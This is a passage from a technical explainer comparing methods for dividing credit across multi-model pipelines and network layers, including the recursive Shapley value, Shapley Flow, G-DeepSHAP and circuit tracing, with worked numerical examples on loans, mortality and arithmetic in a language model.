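- **Flow nullity:** an edge that makes no difference in its node's game carries nothing. The graph includes one redundant edge, and its credit is 0.
- **Flow linearity:** this is Shapley's linearity, applied at each node. If $X_5$ were $2X_2$ instead of $X_2$, its route would carry 4 instead of 2.

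Singal and Michailidis prove that RSV is the only method that satisfies these axioms. They apply Shapley's original theorem separately at each node. Flow conservation takes the place of efficiency because a node with no active outgoing edges can't affect the output and would have received no credit.

Another application of RSV is a simulated case of discrimination. In the model, race and sex (coded as 0 or 1) affect a person's chance of a high income directly, and also through education, marital status and working hours. For a 40-year-old, changing both codes from 0 to 1 raises the chance from 0.46 to 0.89. RSV assigns 0.20 of this 0.43 to the direct edge from race and 0.19 to the direct edge from sex. The rest, about a tenth of the total, goes through the other variables.

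For comparison, Singal and Michailidis compute Pearl's path-specific effects, which let the change travel along one path while all other edges carry baseline values. These add up to 0.54, more than the total effect. But the two direct edges account for 89% of the 0.54, close to their 91% share of the total under RSV, so rescaling the path-specific effects would have worked nearly as well here. Rescaling can't help when every path-specific effect is zero, as in $Y = X_1X_2$.

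Another version of the model adds a variable for where the person lives, which depends on race and affects both education and income. Edges are useful here because a court might consider unequal access to education unfair but accept that incomes are higher where living costs are higher. RSV gives the edge from location to education 0.01 of a total effect of 0.16 in one setting, and 0.02 of 0.19 in another where race has a stronger effect on location.

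### A case where the two methods disagree

The two methods give the same results in the linear examples and in $Y = X_1X_2$. Both always give each original input its ordinary Shapley value, but they can assign different credit to the edges further down.

Consider a small invented pipeline in which two inputs, $A$ and $B$, both go from 0 to 1:

$$M = A + B,\qquad N = M,\qquad Y = M^2N$$

$M$ and $N$ go from 0 to 2, so $Y$ goes from 0 to 2² × 2 = 8. Both methods give 4 to $A$ and 4 to $B$, so $M$ receives 8, which must be divided between its direct edge to $Y$ and the route through $N$.

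RSV uses the value of $Y$ for each set of active outgoing edges at $M$. With only the direct edge active, $Y$ receives 2 from $M$ and the baseline value 0 from $N$, so $Y$ is 2² × 0 = 0. With only the route through $N$ active, $Y$ is 0² × 2 = 0. With both active, $Y$ is 2² × 2 = 8. The first edge activated adds 0 and the second adds 8, so each edge gets 4 when averaged over the two orders.

In Shapley Flow, the messages from $A$ and $B$ reach $M$ one after the other. $M$ first becomes 1 and sends that value along both routes, and later becomes 2 and does so again. The order of $A$ and $B$ makes no difference, but on each of these two visits either of $M$'s edges can go first. That leaves four cases:

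| First route on visit 1 | First route on visit 2 | Credit of direct edge | Credit of route through N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Direct | Through N | 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Through N | Direct | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Through N | Through N | 1 + 6 = 7 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Average** | | **5** | **3** |

In the top row, for instance, the direct edge first delivers a 1 while $N$ is still 0, so $Y$ stays at 0. $N$ then becomes 1 and $Y$ rises to 1. On the second visit, the direct edge delivers a 2 while $N$ is still 1, which raises $Y$ from 1 to 4. Finally, $N$ becomes 2 and $Y$ rises from 4 to 8.

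The gap arises because the two methods differ in what an edge delivers when it isn't passing on the new value. In RSV, it delivers the baseline value, which is 0 here. Anything multiplied by 0 is 0, so squaring $M$ in $Y$ makes no difference. In Shapley Flow, an edge that hasn't yet been updated on the second visit still delivers the 1 from the first. With both values at 1, raising the direct value to 2 adds 3 to $Y$, while raising $N$ to 2 adds only 1.

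Replacing $A$ and $B$ with a single input that moves $M$ from 0 to 2 in one step tests this diagnosis. No edge then holds an intermediate value, and Shapley Flow also gives 4 and 4. With four inputs that add 0.5 each, it gives the direct edge 5.25. As the number of equal inputs grows, the direct edge's credit approaches 16/3, or about 5.33, which is two-thirds of the total. RSV gives the direct edge 4 in every case.

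Neither pattern is obviously better. The Shapley Flow credits depend on how many pieces the change arrives in, even though $M$ and everything after it stay the same. RSV, on the other hand, would split the credit equally for any product of powers of $M$ and $N$, even $M^{10}N$, where many people would expect the direct edge to get more than half. The two-to-one split that Shapley Flow approaches at least matches the exponents in $M^2N$.

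### What does "unique solution" mean?

Singal and Michailidis argue that anyone who believes in the flow axioms should use only RSV. Shapley Flow's uniqueness theorem supports an equally strong claim for Shapley Flow. The two theorems can both be true because their axioms apply to different sets of scenarios. RSV includes the scenario where $Y$ receives a 2 from $M$ and a 0 from $N$, which never occurs in a depth-first history, while Shapley Flow includes a 2 from $M$ with a 1 from $N$, which never occurs in RSV.

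As a result, each method can violate the other's axioms. In RSV's game at $M$, the two outgoing edges are interchangeable because either one alone produces 0. Flow symmetry therefore requires them to receive equal credit, but Shapley Flow gives them 5 and 3.

The opposite case uses the same $A$, $B$, $M$ and $N$, but $Y$ is now an alarm for out-of-date copies, which is 1 if the direct edge delivers a 2 while $N$ is 0, and 0 otherwise. No depth-first history sets off the alarm, so both routes out of $M$ are dummies for Shapley Flow and get 0. RSV includes this combination. The direct edge adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 1/2. The route through $N$ gets −1/2 because it turns the alarm off when it comes second. These credits add up to the correct total of 0, but they break Shapley Flow's dummy axiom.

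So the attribution is unique only once someone has decided what counts as a scenario, and that decision strongly affects the result. RSV applies Shapley's own axioms at each node, and its more debatable step is the definition of $v_j$. In Shapley Flow, the more debatable step is the choice of permitted histories and their equal weights. Singal and Michailidis acknowledge that other sets of properties may be reasonable and suggest alternative axioms as a subject for further research.

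The same caution applies to implementation invariance, another property that both methods have. The credits of the original inputs stay the same when someone redraws the graph in more detail without changing how the output depends on the inputs. Singal and Michailidis use a standard puzzle in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Either rock would break it, but Suzy's gets there first. A simple graph connects both throws directly to the bottle, while a more detailed one includes whether each rock hits. RSV gives each child 1/2 in both graphs. Path-specific effects give each child 1, which adds up to twice the actual effect.

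This is consistent, but it gives Billy half the credit for breaking a bottle that his rock never touched. If the throws count as two successive changes, first Suzy's and then Billy's, Suzy gets 1 and Billy gets 0. Here too, the answer depends on how one describes the change before any axiom applies.

An engineer choosing between RSV and Shapley Flow can ask what the pipeline would do if a link stopped updating. If the next component would fall back on a fixed default, and that default is the baseline, RSV tests the right situation. If it would keep using the last cached value, Shapley Flow is closer, though the match is imperfect because a real run might compute $M$ only once, after both inputs have arrived, and never produce the intermediate value 1. Reports of edge credits for a non-linear pipeline should therefore name the rule that produced them.

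### How much computation do they need?

Linear systems are cheap for both methods. Shapley Flow needs only one ordering, since all orderings give the same credits. For RSV, Singal and Michailidis derive a formula that amounts to the following:

$$\pi_{jk} = \Delta_j\, a_{jk}\, T_k$$

$\Delta_j$ is the change in $X_j$, $a_{jk}$ is the coefficient on the edge from $j$ to $k$, and $T_k$ is the change in $Y$ per unit change in $X_k$ by all routes (so $T_k = 1$ when $k$ is $Y$ itself). One forward pass through the graph computes every $\Delta_j$ and one backward pass computes every $T_k$, which together take time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. In the opening example, the edge from $X_1$ to $X_2$ gets a credit of 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, which is Wright's answer.

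Non-linear systems are much harder. In the worst case, the number of operations needed to compute the exact RSV grows exponentially with the number of edges. Singal and Michailidis looked for a fast formula for equations that include products of two variables, and found even that case challenging. An exact calculation for the seven variables in their first discrimination example used 10,000 random draws of the noise and took around ten minutes on an eight-core computer.

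For larger graphs, they estimate RSV by Monte Carlo sampling. They write an edge's credit as a sum over the paths that lead to it from the artificial source. For each path, they randomly switch the other edges leaving the path's nodes on or off. They then compute the output for every on-off combination of the path's own edges, including the edge of interest, and combine the results with alternating signs. The average over many samples is an unbiased estimate of the path's contribution. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and the probability of an error above any given size falls exponentially as the number of samples grows.

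Singal and Michailidis tested this on layered graphs in which every node multiplies all its parents, because symmetry then gives the exact answer. With three layers of seven nodes and around 100 edges, estimating the credit of one edge took 10 seconds for 100 samples and 90 seconds for 900. With five layers, 900 samples took around seven hours. Adding layers increases the running time because it increases both the number of paths and the number of on-off combinations on each path. They suggest sampling these as well, and running the samples in parallel.

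Shapley Flow has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues averaged over 10,000 random orderings in their experiments, and for each ordering a depth-first search has to follow every path from the source to the output. In the layered graphs that Singal and Michailidis used, that would mean 7³ = 343 paths per ordering with three layers and 7⁵ = 16,807 with five. If a component on these paths is a slow or expensive model, rerunning it could easily take up most of the time or money spent.

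### Extensions

The original RSV covered only deterministic systems. Singal and Michailidis's 2024 version allows random noise at every node and divides the change in the expected output. It can also divide the change in a quantile or the variance, with the same axioms and sampling procedure. A lender could use this to ask which edges make an applicant's predicted risk more uncertain, as well as which raise it.

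The 2024 version can also explain an individual case by inferring the noise values that fit what is known about the person, running the baseline and actual inputs with that noise, and dividing the difference between the two outputs. Inferring the noise matters when the equations are only approximate, because two people with the same race, age and sex can still have different amounts of education.

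Singal and Michailidis leave open how much hidden common causes or errors in the estimated equations would affect RSV. They consider it critical to find out before anyone uses the method in sensitive cases such as discrimination.

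## How can an explanation be passed back through a chain of different models?

Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value both require rerunning the whole pipeline many times. A bank can't do that if other companies own the fraud and credit models and won't share them. Chen and colleagues designed G-DeepSHAP for this situation. Each owner explains only their own model and passes the result back to the owner of the model before it. This is also much faster than rerunning the pipeline, but the resulting credits are approximations, and they can be badly wrong when one stage applies a cut-off to the output of another.

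### The rescale rule

G-DeepSHAP extends a rule for neural networks from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). A neural network alternates weighted sums with simple non-linear functions of a single number. The gradient, a common measure of an input's influence, describes how the output responds to a tiny change in that input. But suppose a network outputs the sum of two inputs, capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. The uncapped sum is 2, so a tiny change to either input has no effect on the output. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 if both inputs were 0.

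DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, compares the actual run with a baseline run and records how much every number in the network changed. Each connection gets a multiplier, which is the credit per unit of change. In a weighted sum, an input's multiplier is its weight. When a non-linear function turns $x$ into $y$, all of the change in $y$ is due to $x$, so the multiplier is

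$$m_{xy} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

This is the rescale rule. In the example, the sum goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and each input gets a credit of 1/2. To go through several layers, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path and adds up the paths:

$$m_{xz} = \sum_j m_{xy_j}\, m_{y_jz}$$

Wright's path coefficients combine in the same way, but DeepLIFT's multipliers hold only for one pair of actual and baseline inputs. DeepLIFT computes the credit for every input in a single backward pass, and the credits add up to the change in the output.

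Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a case where the rescale rule gives a misleading result. A network can compute the smaller of two inputs as $i_1 - \max(0, i_1 - i_2)$. If $i_1$ goes from 0 to 5 and $i_2$ from 0 to 3, the output goes from 0 to 3. The rescale rule attributes all of this change to $i_2$, the smaller input, but the Shapley value is 1.5 for each input, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Their alternative rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions to each non-linear function separately, and in this case it gives each input the correct 1.5.

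### From layers to whole models

Chen and colleagues show that the stages of such a calculation can be any models, not just layers of one network, as long as each has an attribution method whose credits add up to the change in that model's output. They use the rescale rule for neural networks, TreeSHAP for models built from decision trees, and an exact formula for linear models.

Number the models from 1 to $k$ in the order in which they run. Let $\Delta_i$ list how much each output of model $i$ changes when the pipeline receives the actual input $x^e$ instead of a single baseline $x^b$. The method starts with the last model and works backwards:

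$$\psi^k = \Phi_k$$

$$\psi^i = \Phi_i\,(\psi^{i+1} \oslash \Delta_i)\quad\text{for } i < k$$

Here $\psi^i$ lists the credit for each input to model $i$, and $\Phi_i$ is a table of how much each input contributed to the change in each output. The symbol $\oslash$ means entry-by-entry division, with a result of 0 wherever the divisor is 0.

In the refused loan example, the bank's model attributed 0.20 of the applicant's excess risk to the credit score. Suppose the applicant's score was 540 and the baseline applicant's was 80 points higher, at 620. Dividing 0.20 by 80 gives 0.0025 of risk per lost point. If the credit model attributes 60 of the lost points to missed payments and 20 to card balances, then missed payments receive 0.15 of the risk and card balances receive 0.05.

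The credits still add up because the 60 and the 20 add up to the 80. The same holds at every stage, so the total stays the same all the way back to the original inputs. This property, called flow conservation, also makes the credits in the middle of the chain meaningful on their own. In one test, Chen and colleagues used a tree-based model to combine the mortality predictions of five neural networks. The intermediate credits revealed that a high prediction from one network lowered the combined prediction, which credits for the original inputs alone wouldn't have shown.

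The last step is to repeat the calculation for each baseline in a chosen set $D$ and average the results:

$$\phi(x^e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x^b\in D}\phi(x^e, x^b)$$

### What goes wrong at a threshold

A hypothetical pipeline has two stages. The first computes a score from two inputs, $s = 2a + b$, and the second flags a case when $s \ge 2$. Both inputs change from 0 to 1, so the score rises from 0 to 3 and the flag changes from 0 to 1.

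The last stage has only one input, so the score gets the full credit of 1. Dividing this credit by the change in the score, which is 3, gives 1/3 per point. The input $a$ contributed two points and $b$ contributed one, so their credits are 2/3 and 1/3. But $b$ never changes the flag. If $a$ is 1, the score is at least 2 with or without $b$, and if $a$ is 0, the score is at most 1. The exact Shapley values are therefore 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.

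The error arises because the calculation uses the second stage at only two scores, 0 and 3, and in effect draws a straight line between them. To find out that $b$ is irrelevant, one has to know what happens at scores of 1 and 2, which are the scores that occur when only one input has changed. Any other threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same credits:

| Second stage flags when | Rescale rule, $a$ | Rescale rule, $b$ | Exact, $a$ | Exact, $b$ |
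|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s \ge 1$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $s \ge 2$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| $s \ge 3$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Averaging over baselines helps a little. If the baselines are the four combinations of 0 and 1, the rule assigns 5/12 to $a$ and 1/12 to $b$, while the exact values are 1/2 and 0. The irrelevant input $b$ now gets a sixth of the total credit instead of a third.

The errors can be much larger when inputs have opposite effects. Suppose a bank approves applicants with scores of 700 or more and the baseline applicant has 699. The actual applicant has a longer credit history, which adds 10 points, and higher card balances, which subtract 8. The score rises by 2 points to 701 and the bank approves the loan. The rule gives a credit of 1/2 per point, so the history gets 5 and the balances get −4. These add up to the correct total of 1, but the exact values are 1 and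 0. RevealCancel would fix this example because it separates positive and negative contributions, but it would not fix the flag example, where both contributions are positive.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the two rules by how they group inputs. The rescale rule puts all inputs in one group, while RevealCancel uses two. Both rules compute exact Shapley values for the groups, then divide each group's credit among its members in proportion to their contributions. More groups would make the result more accurate, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

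Chen and colleagues prove that if every stage is linear, the straight line is correct and so are the credits. The convention for dividing by zero creates an exception. If the score is $a - b$ and both inputs rise by 1, the score does not change, so both inputs get 0 instead of their exact credits, 1 and −1. DeepLIFT avoids this by using the gradient when a change is close to zero.

These examples also show why G-DeepSHAP lacks implementation invariance, a limit its authors acknowledge. Someone could replace the two-stage flagging pipeline with one decision tree that takes $a$ and $b$ directly and gives the same output as the pipeline for every input. TreeSHAP would give credits of 1 and 0 for that tree, so the explanation depends on where the engineers divided the system. Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value don't have this problem.

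### How the baseline changes the question

DeepSHAP, which preceded G-DeepSHAP, used the average input as its only baseline. Chen and colleagues prove that independent SHAP requires computing credits for each baseline separately and then averaging them. The two procedures agree for linear models but not in general. In the flagging example, half of the four baseline cases are flagged, which leaves 1/2 to explain. The average case, with $a$ and $b$ both at 0.5, has a score of 1.5 and is not flagged, so using it as the baseline would leave 1 to explain.

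A single baseline can also hide the importance of features that the input shares with it. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's decisions on pictures of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich. The black pixels got almost no credit when the baseline was an all-black image, because they did not differ from it. They got a large share of the credit when the baselines were 1,000 random training images.

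The choice of baseline matters just as much when every candidate is sensible. For the 74-year-old man in the mortality example, physical activity gained credit when the baseline changed from 1,000 people in the general population to 1,000 men over 60. Chen and colleagues suggested in a preprint that this happened because older people are less active, so he stood out more among them. In the published paper, they suggest instead that activity may do more for life expectancy at older ages. We can't tell from the credits alone whether the change reflects how active the baseline group is or how much activity affects health at older ages.

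To make the choice of comparison group less arbitrary, Chen and colleagues recommend grouping people by important characteristics that they can't change. They used a standard clustering algorithm to form eight groups by age and gender, then explained the predictions for 1,137 men aged 62 to 75. They also tested the explanations by ablation, replacing each man's features with the older men's average, starting with the features that had the most credit. Credits relative to other older men predicted the effects much better than credits relative to the general population. This is unsurprising because the test also used older men as the comparison group, but it confirms that the two sets of credits measure different things.

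If a lending applicant is compared only with a group of people of the same gender, gender can't receive any attribution, even if the model uses it directly. This is convenient for advice on what to change, but an auditor looking for discrimination would need a baseline that includes other genders.

Researchers still adjust the baseline but keep the rescale rule. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for systems that detect network attacks. It replaces the usual all-zero baseline with an observed record, chosen with the model's decision boundary in mind, so that inputs are compared with real traffic.

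### Tests on images and on a units error

Chen and colleagues compared G-DeepSHAP with three methods that treat the whole pipeline as a black box. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to the outputs for many subsets of inputs. IME estimates them by sampling orders in which to add the inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the pipeline's behaviour near the case being explained.

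The first pipeline recognised handwritten zeros. A neural network turned each image into 100 features, and a tree-based model used these to decide whether the digit was a zero, with 99.8% accuracy. Each test explained five images relative to 100 random baseline images. The researchers then set the 10% of pixels with the most positive or most negative credit to their baseline averages and measured how much the prediction changed. They repeated this with 20 sets of images. G-DeepSHAP gave credit to the pixels of the digit and also to the empty space in the middle of a zero, which it would have missed with an all-white baseline.

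The second experiment explained errors instead of predictions. A model's loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and one can treat the loss calculation as an extra stage after the model. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. In the last four years of the test data, they deliberately entered people's weights in pounds instead of kilograms.

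This mistake was hard to see in the model's overall performance. Chen and colleagues report in the preprint that the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person who died above a random survivor, fell only from 0.868 to 0.860. Explanations of the predictions didn't make the mistake obvious either, because the credits for weight followed much the same pattern as before. Explanations of the loss did reveal it, but only among the people who died. The model treated a higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights made its predictions worse for these people but made correct predictions for survivors more confident.

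The loss credits also pointed to a problem that nobody had planted. Blood lead contributed much more to the loss in the later surveys than in the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues checked this by replacing the lead values of the ten people with the largest credits in each period, and found that lead did affect the model's performance more in the later data.

### Three owners, one explanation

The simulated loan pipeline used data on real homeowners who had applied for credit, with 22 features for each applicant. Chen and colleagues gave a "fraud" model three features about when the applicant had opened accounts, and a "credit" model nine features about payment history. The bank's final model received the other ten features and the scores from those two models. Because the data contained no cases of fraud, the fraud model learned to predict whether people would repay, as the other models did.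 The bank's model had an AUC of 0.681, which is fairly weak.

The owners can produce a joint explanation in four steps:

1. All three agree on a set of baseline applicants.
2. The bank explains its own model and sends each score's credit to the company that supplied the score.
3. The fraud and credit companies divide that credit among their own input features.
4. They send the results back to the bank, which combines them with the credits of its own ten features.

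The owners can keep their models private, but they have to exchange a lot of numbers. The division uses one baseline at a time, so the bank has to send a separate credit for every pair of applicant and baseline. With the experiment's 1,000 applicants and 100 baselines, that is 100,000 credits for each score.

The joint explanation showed which facts mattered behind the scores. For example, the fraud score favoured applicants whose oldest account had been open for many months. The credit score favoured those with few months since their last delinquency, which seems backwards. The data may use a special low value for people who have never been delinquent. A lender would have to check this before telling applicants about the result.

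Here is how G-DeepSHAP compared with the other methods in the three experiments:

| Pipeline | Speed of G-DeepSHAP | Ablation results |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten zeros | About 10 times faster than the next fastest, KernelSHAP | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME |
| Mortality loss | About 100 times faster than all three | Best for negative credits, close to the best for positive ones |
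| Loans | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, about 10 times faster than LIME | Similar to KernelSHAP and IME, much better than LIME |

The speed advantage depends partly on settings. In the image test, each of the other methods used 100,000 samples. With fewer samples, they would have been faster, but their results would have been noisier. Still, the differences are large enough to matter to anyone who has to explain thousands of decisions.

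The ablation tests depend mainly on how the features are ranked, so their results are weaker evidence than they look. In the flagging example, the rule gives $a$ more credit than $b$, and removing $a$ removes the flag. The method would therefore pass the test even though it gives a third of the credit to an input that has no effect. The bank's model consists of decision trees, which use only thresholds. Its 100 trees probably smooth out much of the error, because many small steps resemble a slope, but the experiment doesn't measure how much remains.

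Chen and colleagues are cautious about their method, G-DeepSHAP, for related reasons. They describe it as a biased estimate of the Shapley values, best suited to debugging or to finding patterns worth further study. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest choosing a method with stronger guarantees and running it to completion, or using a model simple enough to interpret directly. Credit decisions are high-stakes, and lenders have legal duties to explain them. But neither alternative may be available when the scores come from proprietary models, so they still consider G-DeepSHAP promising there.

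### Explanations can leak private data

Explanations can reveal private data even when the models themselves are kept private. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes an attack on commercial prediction services. The attacker submits their own inputs to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then reconstructs another person's features from that person's explanation. The attack works best on neural networks and on the features that matter most to the model. It works even if the person's record wasn't in the training data, so protections against memorising that data don't prevent it. For linear regression with exact Shapley values, the reconstruction can be perfect.

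In the loan pipeline, the bank might therefore be able to infer parts of an applicant's credit file from the credits it gets back. One defence is to add random noise to the credits before sharing them. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) applies such noise in a simulation of three institutions that train a fraud model together. The noise affects only the explanations, so the model's predictions don't change. But adding independent noise to each credit would generally stop the credits from adding up, and could give an applicant a wrong reason.

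### What happens in longer chains?

The pipelines in these experiments had at most two models in a row. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied longer chains of organisations that pass explanations along. Each organisation's explanation is a local linear approximation, similar to LIME's, which it combines with its suppliers' explanations using a chain rule. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues prove that if each approximation contains some random error, the expected squared error of the combined explanation has an upper bound that grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and that this bound is tight, meaning some cases reach it.

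To test this, they simulated supply chains of small neural networks with 12 original input features. Each network received those features and the outputs of its suppliers. In each of 50 trials, they explained 100 cases both by combining the suppliers' explanations and by applying LIME to the whole system at once. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains got longer and as each network had more suppliers.

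Hopkins and colleagues also measured how far a person would have to move in an explanation's suggested direction to change the decision. The distance was consistently longer with the combined explanations, so following them would take more effort for the same result. This doesn't directly test G-DeepSHAP, which compares an input with a distant baseline and keeps the total credit fixed at every stage. But a fixed total doesn't prevent errors in how the credit is divided, as the credits of 5 and −4 showed, and each further stage passes on the errors of the stages after it.

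Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a legal requirement to explain decisions would have to either limit the length and width of supply chains or demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as the chains grow. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), few or no standards exist for explanations that cross organisational boundaries, and it is still unclear whether explaining only the last model should be enough.

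### When one organisation can run everything

An organisation that owns the whole chain can avoid the straight-line approximation by running the pipeline on mixed inputs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) compares ways of doing this for banks' credit-loss forecasting systems. These systems combine loan data, economic scenarios, several models and manual adjustments, all of which may change between forecasts. Analysts often replace the old inputs with the new ones one at a time and record how much the forecast changes at each step. These changes add up to the total difference between the forecasts, but their sizes depend on the order in which the inputs are replaced.

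The Shapley value doesn't, but with $k$ inputs it takes $2^k - 2$ extra runs, or 30 for five inputs and 32,766 for 15. Mei and Lin suggest grouping related inputs and averaging only over orders that keep each group together, which gives a different allocation, the Owen value. For 15 inputs in five groups of three, their formula gives at most 510 extra runs. This method needs fewer runs because it changes the rule for dividing credit, so the bank has to justify the groups, preferably before it sees the results.

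Thresholds cause trouble here too. Gradient-based methods take little compute, but risk models often sort balances and other quantities into buckets, and the gradient inside a bucket is zero. Methods that only compare complete runs don't have this problem. However, they need every mixture of old and new inputs to run, and some may not, for example when a new model needs a data format that the old loan file lacks. In that case, Mei and Lin recommend treating the model and the file as a single input. They compare the methods by compute and requirements and do not report results on actual forecasts.

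The same approach can divide credit among models. In *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), Mei and Lin split the gap between predicted and actual losses among three models, one each for defaults, the share of a loan lost in a default, and early repayments. The baseline uses the actual values of all three quantities, and adding a model means replacing the actual value with that model's prediction. Three models give only eight combinations, so the exact Shapley value is easy to compute.

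*SETA* also relies on complete runs, but it looks for faults in individual components. It records what each component receives and produces, alters the original input or an intermediate value, and replays the whole chain along the same route. It then scores how each component's behaviour changed. The paper tests it on a railway vision system and a system that reads text from images. Like the forecasting methods, it needs access to every stage, which the bank in the loan example doesn't have.

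## How is an output traced back through the layers of a neural network?

A neural network is itself a pipeline whose components are its layers. It is easier to explain than the loan pipeline in one respect, because anyone with full access to the network can record every intermediate number and rerun the network with any of them changed. But there can be millions of these numbers, and nobody decided what each one should mean, as someone did for the credit score. An explanation therefore needs units that a person can understand, as well as a rule for passing credit backwards through the layers.

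### Relevance, attention and messages

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, supplies only the rule. It treats the output as a quantity of relevance and hands it back one layer at a time. In the simplest version, each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

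Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ (the number it outputs), and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to $j$. Apart from constant terms, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The rescale rule is similar but divides up the change from a baseline instead of the activation.

Researchers have since designed many other propagation rules for particular kinds of layer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, object that different rules give different scores, which makes it hard to say what a score means or which rule is better. Conservation alone isn't enough to answer either question.

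Attention rollout and attention flow, both from a 2020 paper by Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema, apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Every layer adds its output to the stream. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. An attention layer contains several heads. Each head assigns a weight to every position it reads from, and these weights add up to 1.

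Rollout averages the attention weights over the heads, adds a share for information that stays at the same position, and multiplies the results across layers. The input tokens' credits add up to 1. Attention flow instead treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow between an input token and the output position. On a single path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, rollout gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while attention flow gives 0.4, the capacity of the narrower pipe. The flow into each intermediate position equals the flow out, but the maximum is calculated separately for each input token, so the tokens' scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

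Neither method accounts for what information the attention heads move, what the MLP layers do with it, or which output the user wants to explain. Both methods give positive credit to tokens that made the answer less likely, as well as to those that made it more likely.

Graph neural networks take a graph, such as a molecule, as their input. At each layer, every node receives messages from its neighbours, so in a three-layer network a message can follow a walk from one atom to a second, on to a third and back to the second. The credit for a single edge combines the contributions of all the walks that use it. GNN-LRP, by Thomas Schnake and colleagues, extends relevance propagation to whole walks, and FlowX, by Shurui Gui and colleagues, estimates credits for them with a method based on the Shapley value. Scoring walks takes a lot of computation, because their number grows exponentially with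 the number of layers.

### Building a substitute for the network

None of these methods makes the units themselves easier to understand. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses features, which are units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or numbers ending in 6.

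They find the features by training a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP layers of the first. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ turns those activations into output at layer $\ell$. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token.

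With the transcoder ready, the method explains one prompt at a time:

1. Replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's imitation. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original network on the prompt, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors (the numbers it uses to rescale the residual stream) at their values from that run.
3. Add back the difference between each MLP output and its imitation as a constant. These differences become error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing explains where they came from.
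4. Draw a graph of the tokens, active features, error nodes and likely outputs, and calculate the weight of every edge.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

After the third step, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but only with the error terms included.

The weight of an edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

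where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is a "virtual weight". The virtual weight adds up all the routes from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, either straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. A source with an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Freezing makes everything between two features linear, so a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Wright's path coefficients apply again, though only for this prompt.

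One of the graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, calculates 36 + 59. It has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. On the first route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which leads to sums ending in 5. The second route leads to sums near 92, and the two together give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same logic would suggest 92.

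### How influence adds up

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step needs a measure of each node's influence through all routes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the influence matrix is

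$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

$A$ covers direct edges, $A^2$ covers routes with two steps, and so on. $I$ is the identity matrix.

An invented graph with three nodes shows the calculation. A token feeds a feature with weight 2 and the output with weight 1, and the feature feeds the output with weight 3. The token is the feature's only source, so that edge becomes 1. The output receives 4 in total, so its edges become 0.25 and 0.75. With the nodes in the order token, feature, output:

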